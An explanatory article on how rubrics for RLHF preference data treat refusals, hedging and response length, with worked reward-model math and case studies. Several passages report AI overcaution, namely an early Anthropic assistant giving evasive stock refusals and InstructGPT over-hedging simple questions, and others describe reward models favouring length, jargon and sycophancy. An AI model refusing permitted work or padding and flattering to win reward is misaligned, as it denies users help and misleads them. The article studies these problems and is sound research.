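# How rubrics for human preference data should treat refusals, hedging and response length

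## What raters are asked to do and what a rubric decides

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of what the models write. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, together called a preference pair, and marks the better response or declares a tie. Developers gather many thousands of these pairs and train the model towards the kind of response that raters choose. Raters work from a rubric, a document that sets out which qualities count, which take priority when they conflict, and what good and bad responses look like.

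Developers use this method where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert argues that judging is easier than writing, because a person who could not produce a good answer can often still tell one from a bad one. He also cautions that the chosen response is only better than the one next to it, and both may be wrong. So the label is only as informative as the rater's idea of "better", and rubrics often leave open three questions on which raters disagree: whether a refusal can beat an answer, whether an unsure answer can beat a sure one, and whether a longer answer is more helpful.

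### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks why the leaves of a basil plant are turning yellow, and the developer has the current model write two responses. Response A names overwatering as the likeliest cause and explains how to check the soil. Response B opens with a paragraph on the history of basil before it gets to the same advice. A rater prefers A. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

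The developer cannot ask a rater about every response the model will ever write, so the next step is to train a substitute. The reward model is a second model, usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Developers fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

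P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73 times in 100. Only the difference matters, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his course on the method, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73 per cent.

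Training then compares the prediction with the label by computing a loss, which it tries to make small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The rater chose A, so the loss is −log(0.73), about 0.31. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been −log(0.27), about 1.31, and training would have changed the scores much more, lowering A's and raising B's. The formula also works in reverse, giving the score gap that best fits a split among raters. If 73 of 100 raters prefer responses like A to responses like B, the gap is 1. If 55 do, it is 0.2, and if the raters split evenly, it is 0.

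In the last step the policy, which is the language model that users will meet, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert gives the objective as an average reward minus a penalty:

J = average of r(prompt, response) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how large the penalty for moving is. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

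Neither model receives the rubric, so it influences the policy only through the raters' choices. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes the instructions to raters as "the spec that actually shapes the labels" and observes that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects those instructions, because companies keep their RLHF work closed. He also warns that training too hard against a reward model amplifies small biases in the labels.

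### One verdict, several scores, and ties

With the simplest rubric, the rater gives one overall verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls this design holistic and contrasts it with two more detailed ones. With an analytic rubric, the rater scores several qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no items, such as "Does the response name the year?"

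Separate scores can show where two raters differ, which a single verdict hides, but they don't resolve the disagreement. Even when two raters agree on every score, the label depends on the weights someone chooses. In an invented example, a refusal scores 2 out of 5 for helpfulness, 5 for honesty and 5 for harmlessness, while a full answer to the same prompt scores 5, 5 and 3. With equal weights, the answer scores higher, 13 to 12. If harmlessness counts twice, the refusal leads 17 to 16.

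NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) published 40,476 preference pairs along with the guidelines for the more than 6,400 raters who judged them. The guidelines ask for five scores per response: correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, verbosity, and overall helpfulness. The rater then compares the two responses on a six-step scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, and justifies the rating in a sentence or two. The guidelines also rank the five scores for this comparison, with overall helpfulness first. But they define overall helpfulness as a score that accounts for the other four and anything else relevant, so raters still do most of the weighing by their own judgment.

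Whether raters may declare a tie also affects the data. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle with the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, where the even number of points forces raters to favor one response. A forced choice yields a label for every pair, but a rater who sees no difference in quality has to choose on some other basis, perhaps position on the screen or more polished formatting. Allowing ties avoids this, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss cannot use a tied pair because it needs a winner and a loser.

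NVIDIA's scale has no tie (there is a separate option for two responses so bad that neither is valid), and a rater who finds the responses equal must mark a slight preference for the shorter one. Averaging can still produce ties. Three to five raters judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most and rounded their average. If two raters slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero, and reward-model training excludes pairs at zero. A rubric that lacks a rule for some kinds of pairs can therefore reduce the number of those pairs in the training data.

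Lambert reports that almost everyone also discards the strength of a preference, reducing the scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta tried to keep the strength in Llama 2 by using a loss function that required a larger score gap for strongly preferred responses, but dropped the idea in Llama 3 after the benefit shrank.

### Refusing, hedging and padding

A borderline request has a plausible legitimate use, but a full answer could also help someone do harm. An example is "Where do people hide GPS trackers on cars?" The person asking may be afraid that a violent former partner is tracking them, or may be a violent former partner who wants to track someone. A model can respond in several ways, as the invented examples below show.

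| Kind of response | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Declines, with no reason and no other help | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with redirection | Declines, says why and offers a safe alternative | "I won't list hiding places, because the list would also help someone track another person. If you think someone is tracking you, a garage or the police can search the car." |
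| Partial answer | Gives the permissible part and withholds the rest | Describes what a tracker looks like and how to search a car, without saying which spots people tend to overlook |
| Full answer | Gives everything the user asked for | Lists the usual hiding places and says which are hardest to find |

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, as when a model will not explain how to kill the weeds in a gravel path because of the word "kill". Whether refusing the tracker question is also over-refusal depends on how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, and raters can only estimate these.

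A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, as in "I'm not sure, but the museum probably closes at five." How much a model should hedge is a question of calibration, the match between how confident it sounds and how often it is right. Suppose a model attaches "probably" to 100 answers. If about 75 of them are right, the word fits. If 99 are right, the model hedges too much, and if 40 are right, it hedges too little. This is a problem for rubric writers because calibration is a property of many answers, and the rater sees only one.

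Padding is text that one could cut without loss to the person who asked. A model might answer a question about the boiling point of water at sea level with "Great question! Water is a fascinating substance with many uses. It boils at 100 °C at sea level. I hope this helps!" Only the third sentence answers the question. Length alone does not make text padding, because the same detail can be useful to one reader and not to another. A remark that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain is padding for someone filling in a quiz but useful to a hiker with a stove.

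### Three pairs that a general instruction leaves open

If the whole rubric is "choose the more helpful, honest and harmless response", a careful rater could pick either response in each of the following invented pairs.

Suppose raters compare two responses to the tracker question. Response A is the refusal with redirection from the table. Response B lists the usual hiding places and advises the user to call the police if they find a device. The prompt does not show whether the user is frightened or a stalker. A rater who imagines a frightened user will find B more helpful and hardly harmful, since the information protects people, while a rater who imagines a stalker will choose A.

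Another user asks when the Suez Canal opened and who was behind it. Response A reads: "I'm not sure. I think it was some time in the 1860s, and a French company may have been involved." Response B states that the canal opened in 1867 and that the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps led the project. A is accurate but not very useful. B is right about de Lesseps, but the canal opened in 1869, and B gives the wrong year without any warning. A rater asked to pick the more honest response would choose A, while a rater asked to pick the more helpful one could choose either, depending on how much harm the wrong year does.

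A third user asks why their sourdough loaf came out dense. Response A says in 40 words that the dough probably did not ferment for long enough, and explains how to check next time. Response B covers six possible causes in 400 words, with a remedy for each. If the cause was too little fermentation, five sixths of B was padding, but if it was the fifth cause on B's list, A was no help.

Published rubrics differ in how much guidance they give on such cases. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that supplies human data, tell raters to rank responses on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness "in that order" and contain no rule on refusals, hedging or length. Read literally, this order favors the full answer in the tracker pair and the dangerous response in every other pair where it is the more useful one. Clients presumably don't want that. The guidelines also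 tell raters to explain any trade-off they made, which records the difficulty but still leaves each rater to resolve it alone.

The NVIDIA guidelines cover refusals, hedging and length, but they don't settle these pairs. Raters tick a box for an "unwarranted refusal" but have no general test of when a refusal is warranted. They also skip requests for unsafe content, whatever the user's intent, so they might never compare the responses to the tracker question. Raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, but the Suez question has one, and the uncertainty comes from the model. The preference for the shorter response applies only to ties, so a rater of the sourdough pair must first decide whether five extra causes are relevant explanation, which the guidelines favour, or irrelevant detail, which they penalise.

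### Human raters, model graders and automatic checks

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check an answer against the known solution or run the code against tests, and reward the policy for passing. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this approach depends on having a verifiable right answer. There is one for the year the Suez Canal opened, but no such test exists for how much to tell a stranger about trackers or how much to write about bread.

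Language models can also apply a rubric to questions of that kind in place of human raters. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that these model graders became useful with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that earlier models were not reliable enough to supervise data. The publisher Manning, in its outline of his textbook, says their labels cost a fraction of what human labels do and describes human labels as noisy but low in bias. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, academic studies find that machine-made preference data perform about as well as human data, yet the leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert acknowledges that nobody outside those companies knows the balance between the two in the latest models.

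The spread of model graders has made written criteria more important. In research since 2025, "rubric" often means a list of criteria for one particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trains policies on weighted lists of this kind and treats an automatic check as the special case of a list with one item. Some human labour has moved from choosing between responses to writing criteria. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a test of models' answers on health. Preference pairs are still used to develop criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write criteria and rewards it when a grader applying them ranks the human-preferred report above the rejected one. If raters chose between the reports under a vague instruction, that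 vagueness carries over into the criteria.

Poor criteria do harm whether people or models apply them. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that low-quality rubrics mislead reward models, and a study in which people agreed significantly more once they shared a rubric. *C2* (2026) trains its grader to classify each rubric as helpful or misleading, and to judge without the misleading ones. It is also not enough for a grader to follow its criteria faithfully. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) distinguishes between the quality of the criteria, how accurately a grader predicts preferences, and how useful its scores are in training.

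Rules can also be lost when a human rubric is adapted for a model grader. When Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt for their own grader, they kept the definition of helpfulness almost unchanged and again ruled out ties. They left out the box for unwarranted refusals, the preference for responses that address uncertainty, and the tie-break in favour of the shorter response. Their grader also trained on the human labels, so it could have learned all three rules from examples. A grader given only the prompt would judge the pairs those rules cover by whatever preferences it had learned in earlier training.

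## How an unstated rule becomes model behaviour

When the rubric has no rule for a pair, raters still have to submit a label, so they decide on some other basis. One might favour the longer answer because they learned at school that length shows effort, while a former forum moderator might favour a refusal because it seems safe. If enough raters share such a habit, their labels lean slightly towards one style, and the reward model scores that style slightly higher. Training can then turn this small difference in score into a large difference in what the policy writes.

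### From a habit to a gap in score

In a hypothetical example, raters compare a long and a short response of equal merit, using a rubric with no rule on length. Half of the raters have no length preference and split evenly. The other half choose the long response 70 per cent of the time. Overall, the long response wins 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that best fits this 60/40 split is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

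Leaving a rule out of the rubric doesn't always have this effect. If half the raters lean 70/30 towards long responses and the other half lean 70/30 towards short ones, the labels split evenly and the gap is zero. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which traces a shift in raters' state through the same stages of training, explains that independent deviations that average zero fade as labels accumulate, while a systematic shift can persist. So a developer can't remove a shared habit by buying more labels, because ten thousand labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 60/40 lean than a hundred would.

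A 60/40 split can also arise in more than one way. Every rater may be nearly indifferent, or 60 per cent may always choose the long response and 40 per cent the short one. The reward model learns a gap of 0.405 in both cases. A developer needs several labels on the same pair to tell them apart. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, because of cost, most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, had a label from only one contractor each.

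### What training does with the gap

Suppose there are only two kinds of response, long and short, with scores r_L and r_S. If the starting model writes a long response with probability q and the trained policy does so with probability p, the training objective (reward minus the KL penalty) becomes

J = p·r_L + (1 − p)·r_S − β [p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference to J. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

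p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r_L − r_S)/β)

Training thus multiplies the odds of a long response by exp(gap/β). For any number of responses, the probability of each one at the optimum is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

With β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.405, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model wrote long and short responses equally often, the trained policy writes about 58 long ones for every short one. About 98% of its responses are then long, although the raters chose the long response only three times in five.

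The table repeats the calculation for smaller leans and for a style that the starting model seldom used, again with β = 0.1.

| Lean in the labels | Score gap | Odds multiply by | Final share, from 50% | Final share, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 0.080 | 2.2 | 69% | 20% |
| 55/45 | 0.201 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 60/40 | 0.405 | 58 | 98% | 86% |

If β were 1, the odds would grow by a factor of only 1.5, and an even split would end at 60/40, the same as among the raters. Any smaller β makes the model's preference stronger than the raters'. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, and the formula then gives a factor of more than 600 million. The actual change in their model may have been much smaller, because the formula describes the end point of training and a real run may stop well short of it.

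### Where the calculation fails

The formula holds for a policy that has reached the optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They note that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, is designed to approximate this optimum only late in a long run and with a flexible enough model. A run that stops early shifts the odds less.

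Some developers have the starting model write N responses to each prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest, instead of training the policy against the reward model. Shapira and colleagues show that this method, called best-of-N, also amplifies whatever is common among high-scoring responses. Only the ranking of the scores matters, not the size of the gap. If every long response outscores every short one by any margin, and the model writes both equally often, best-of-N selects a short response only when all N are short. With N = 4, it selects a long response 94 per cent of the time, even if raters favoured long responses by only 51 to 49.

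The starting model must also write both styles. If it hedges once in a million answers, a factor of 58 raises this to about once in 17,000, which is still too rare for users to notice. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. If a model almost always corrects the belief at the start, there is little agreement to amplify.

The two styles were also equal in merit in the example, which is rarely true of real responses. If the short responses were better in other ways by more than 0.405 points, training would favour them despite the raters' habit. The spread of scores within each style matters too, because exp(r/β) gives the highest scores far more weight. In an invented case, every direct answer scores 0.3, while 90% of hedged answers score 0 and 10% score 1. The direct answers have the higher average, 0.3 against 0.1,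 and with β = 1 training makes them more common. With β = 0.1, the few high-scoring hedged answers outweigh the direct ones, and the odds of hedging grow about 110-fold. A developer who compares only average scores could therefore wrongly predict which style training will favour.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns exactly the bias in the labels. It may learn a weaker bias, because other features of the responses outweigh it, or a stronger one, because style is easier to learn than accuracy. Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in favour of sycophantic answers were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the size of the effect of rater bias in deployed systems has not been measured. Developers' reports about their own models are less controlled, but they cover hedging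 and refusals.

### InstructGPT and the instruction to reward humility

OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately. It listed factors such as the cannonball's density and the pumpkin's material, then gave possible outcomes from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would probably explode. They count over-hedging among the model's simple mistakes, since it sometimes responds that a question has no one answer when the context makes one fairly clear.

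They attribute this to instructions that told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have tended to reward hedged responses in general, and the reward model learned this preference. If so, the rubric did have a rule that affected hedging, but raters or the reward model extended it to questions where there was little uncertainty. Writing a rule down doesn't prevent this problem if the rule names a virtue without specifying when it applies.

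But Ouyang and colleagues only "suspect" this, and they call it a partial cause. They noticed the behaviour while using the model, chose the pumpkin prompt to illustrate it, and did not report how often it occurred. They also did not compare labels collected with and without the instruction. They write elsewhere in the paper that the exact effect of different instructions on the data and the model needs more study.

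Another possible cause is that the confident responses in the data were often false, so the reward model learned to score hedging highly from raters who made no mistake. For example, the original GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the cannonball would bounce off it. A rater choosing between the two replies would rightly prefer the hedged one, but the label wouldn't record why. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same pairs to two groups of raters, one with the instruction and one without, and train a policy on each set of labels.

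InstructGPT was also trained under one order of priorities and evaluated under another. For the training labels, raters treated helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except when an answer was much more helpful and the task was low-stakes. The researchers explain that they chose this order because it is "what we really care about".

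Ouyang and colleagues deliberately did not rank harmlessness first during training, because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They thought this would be difficult because applications differ in how much risk they can tolerate, and because the model might generalise too far and decline innocent requests. They left the problem for later work and let the model comply with harmful requests in the meantime. They say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it follows the user's instruction in most cases, even when this could lead to harm in the real world. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

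One would expect that outcome from labels that put helpfulness first, though again nobody trained a second model on the opposite order to compare. The switch also makes the over-hedging harder to explain. A rater who puts helpfulness first should mark down a response that avoids a simple question, so either the instruction about humility outweighed the general order of priorities, or the alternatives in those pairs were worse. It isn't clear from the published account which of these happened.

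### Raters who rewarded evasive replies

Anthropic's early assistants had a similar problem with refusals. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier model, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, that often refused to answer controversial questions. It gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive prompts. After a user made an objectionable request, the model could also keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

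The company had collected its labels for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and were told to choose the more harmless response. A bare refusal can hardly lose under that rule. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but completely useless. The instruction did not cover how a model should decline, so raters had no reason to prefer a refusal with redirection over a bare one, and some reason to prefer a bare refusal over any answer that touched on the subject.

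In their introduction, the researchers state without qualification that the evasiveness was due to raters who rewarded it. Later in the paper, they write that the instruction "likely" produced a good deal of data favouring evasive replies, and that these data "likely" led the reward model to reward them. A footnote adds another possible cause, which is that raters had to pick the more harmful response at each step of the conversation instead of the more harmless one. No experiment in the paper varies only the instruction, so the account is a well-informed judgement by people who knew the data.

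Bai and colleagues changed the instruction for the comparison tests in the 2022 paper. When two responses were about equally harmless, raters were now to prefer the one that explained its objection over the one that avoided the subject. The human-labelled training data still came from before the change. Under the new instruction, the harmlessness rating of the model trained on those labels fell during the later stages of training. The researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, as it had learned to be from the old labels, and that raters now marked it down for this. That would fit the amplification formula, since more training brings the policy closer to the optimum, where the lean towards evasion is largest.

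The new instruction also seems to have changed how the models compared. The gap in harmlessness scores between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than in earlier work. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on evasiveness, but they had also switched from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk to workers at Surge AI, which could account for some of the difference.

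Their own remedy replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a model grader that applied 16 written principles. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". This doesn't isolate the effect of the written principles either, because the method also had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses before any comparison took place. With too much training on the new labels, the assistant also added stock reassurance to its answers to most hostile prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage preachy and accusatory responses seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

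### How much of the gain was length

Researchers have tested length more directly than hedging or refusals. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three public collections of preference pairs: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (answers from technical forums) and RLCD (conversations). They measured the bias towards longer responses at each stage. All the policies started from versions of Llama-7B, a small language model from Meta, that had already been trained to follow instructions.

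| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human raters | Upvotes from forum users | A model prompted to write better and worse responses |
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length in tokens, before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
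| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT labels favour longer responses only slightly, since always choosing the longer response would match the raters' choice 55.7 per cent of the time. Yet the reward model trained on those labels gave scores that correlated strongly with length, and the policy trained on those scores more than doubled the length of its answers.

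To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses whose lengths differed by no more than 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, scores barely improved within groups, so almost all of the gain came from the shift towards longer responses. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, probably because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

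They then discarded the learned reward model and rewarded the policy for length alone. The reward peaked at a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT) and fell on either side of it. Policies trained this way beat the starting model about as often as those trained on human or other preferences (last two rows of the table). The judges were language models simulating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may also favour long responses.

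That bias can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also had the starting model write eight responses and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of contests against ordinary responses, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers hypothesise that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to write longer responses by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, its win rate on WebGPT dropped to 53 per cent. The experiment shows that a reward with no information about quality can reproduce most of the measured gain, but not that the extra text was padding.

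Singhal and colleagues also tested whether a bias towards length in the labels caused the same bias in the reward model. They removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every difference in length, then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack. The policy trained on the balanced Stack data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and won 57 per cent of contests against the policy from the unbalanced data. In these two collections, the bias in the labels was therefore a cause of the bias in the reward model, and on Stack removing it also changed the policy.

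On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the labels does not reliably solve the problem. It also made all three reward models less accurate at predicting preferences, and the one for WebGPT ended up barely better than chance. Part of the problem may be that length is easy to learn. When the researchers looked at individual training pairs, the reward models gave neither response a clearly higher score in most of them. Where they did, the scores usually followed length, even when this made the prediction wrong.

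According to the formula, a stronger KL penalty should also reduce the lean. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty from 0.04 to 0.12, the average response on WebGPT shrank from 230 tokens to 120, close to where it had started. But on Stack and RLCD the stronger penalty made almost no difference to length. Real responses differ in many more ways than the two styles in the worked example, and under a KL penalty a policy can change whichever features raise reward with the least divergence.

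None of this evidence shows that a gap in a rubric caused the preference for longer answers. Forum users upvote answers without a rubric, and the RLCD labels come from the way a model wrote the responses. For WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues didn't examine whether the raters' instructions on length, or the lack of them, caused the preference. Raters may also have preferred longer answers because those answers contained more of what they wanted.

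### When reward models and people disagree about style

Separating style from content requires pairs of responses that differ only in style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues built such pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, for example by adding redundant phrases to make it longer. The model then rewrote that version to remove the feature, and they compared the two rewrites so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both.

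For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions, each with a pair of responses. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, scored the same responses, and three commercial language models also judged them. Across the five features, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in about 39 per cent of cases.

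The researchers also computed the correlation between a response having a feature and being preferred. The average was −0.12 for the human judges, a slight dislike, and +0.36 for a reward model. A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation in preferences unexplained, so these features don't determine the reward model's choice, but they push it in the opposite direction from the human preferences it is meant to represent.

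Features differed in ways the averages don't show. Reward models and people disagreed least about lists, even though the models favoured responses formatted as lists in 89.5 per cent of pairs, because the human judges liked lists too. The models' handling of jargon is a clearer fault. They went against the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, although the training data leaned only slightly towards jargon. When only one response contained jargon, the label favoured that response 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent for lists.

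These figures are consistent with a reward model that amplifies a small bias before policy training begins, which the worked example assumed does not happen. They don't prove it, because people may react differently to a feature when it is the only difference between two responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this may be why human preferences for lists and jargon differed between the training data and their own pairs.

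Their intervention is better evidence that the labels are the cause. They took pairs from the training data, rewrote the losing response to exaggerate a feature, kept the label, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but only by about 3 for length. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did, and the extra training made them favour the features too little. A rubric that penalised every list or every agreeable sentence could overcorrect models in the same way.

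The pairs were all in English, with a single question each, and the exaggerated features came from a model's rewriting rather than everyday writing. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models, so they measured how the labels affected scores rather than what a user would read.

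## Finding where raters disagree and deciding who settles it

A rubric writer can't foresee every kind of pair that needs a rule, so the first step is a pilot. Before the developer pays for the main collection, several raters label the same pairs under a draft rubric and give a reason for each choice. The writer then looks at the pairs the raters disagreed on, works out why they disagreed, and decides which disputes to settle with a rule.

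### Running the pilot

Having more raters judge each pair of responses reveals more disagreements. Suppose 60 per cent of all possible raters would choose the longer response in a pair. Two raters who judge independently will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of the time, so the pair will look settled slightly more than half the time. With four raters, the chance of any disagreement is 1 − 0.6⁴ − 0.4⁴, or about 84 per cent. A fifth rater raises it to 91 per cent.

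Extra raters show that a pair divides people, but not whether each person has a firm view. The writer can test this by showing each rater some of the pairs again a week later. Raters with a firm view will repeat their choice, while those who pick the longer response six times in ten will repeat theirs only 52 per cent of the time. Swapping the position of the responses in half of the repeats also reveals any rater who tends to favour the response on the left.

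Raters should write their reasons before they see anyone else's labels, and they need a way to mark a tie or to say that they cannot judge. For overall agreement, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs, and chance would produce 50 agreements, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On scales with several steps, researchers often use a weighted version that counts each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between opposite ends of a five-step scale then counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one step.

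The pilot should use the same format as the main collection. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data, once by choosing the better response and once by scoring each response separately from 1 to 5. The same two students judged each pair both times, under instructions that deliberately left "quality" undefined. Agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for separate scores. But students strongly disagreed on mostly different items in each format, with an overlap of 0.25 on a measure where 1 means identical sets. A student's choice in the comparison matched the preference implied by their own separate scores only 60 per cent of the time, if ties count as a separate answer.

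Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every condition. Some of the low overlap between the items disputed in different formats may be chance, because two raters might also disagree on different items if they repeated the task in the same format. Either way, a rubric writer shouldn't treat one disagreement as proof that raters will always disagree on a pair.

### Sorting the disagreements

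In this invented example, four raters judge the sourdough pair, in which a 40-word answer names one likely cause of a dense loaf and a 400-word answer covers six. Marta picks the short answer because the user "asked for a reason and got one". Joe picks the long one because it covers more causes. Irene picks the short one because, she writes, the long one never mentions fermentation. Paul picks the long answer, then the short one a week later, and gives "better answer" as his reason both times.

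Irene made an error, since the long answer does discuss fermentation. The writer can correct her label without adding a rule. But if several raters miss the same passage, perhaps because they have too little time to read 400 words, the task needs changing. To check a claim such as the year the Suez Canal opened, raters may need a reference answer or time to look it up.

Paul seems to have no settled opinion about this pair, so his label should count for little or nothing. If most raters waver as he does, the responses are close to equal, and the writer can leave the pair as a tie. Any rule for choosing between them would be a tie-break, which can be useful for consistency but wouldn't reflect what people prefer.

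Marta and Joe are both accurate. Suppose each also makes the same choice as before when asked again. They may still be answering different questions. The writer can ask them to judge again under a stated assumption, such as that the user wants to fix the next loaf and hasn't said what they have tried. If they now agree, the draft rubric didn't say which user to imagine, and adding a sentence will fix that. If Joe still wants all six causes because he likes to understand how bread works, he and Marta have different tastes. More precise wording won't remove that difference, so someone has to decide whose preference counts.

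It helps to check for errors first, then for wavering, and then for a missing rule, because a careless or undecided rater can look like someone with unusual values. Repeated pairs alone cannot reveal a missing rule, because raters can interpret the same word differently and each still be consistent. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Their stated reasons show the difference, though a follow-up conversation may be necessary when the reasons are as short as Paul's.

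### What divides raters in two public datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the best available evidence of how often each kind of dispute arises. They obtained the individual labels for two collections of preference pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only with combined labels.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four raters, who chose a response or a tie and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection, has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters, who scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference.

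By this definition, about 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The two collections used different prompts, raters and formats, so the gap doesn't show that one set of instructions was better. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who downloaded it would have missed many of the disputes.

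Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to each.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
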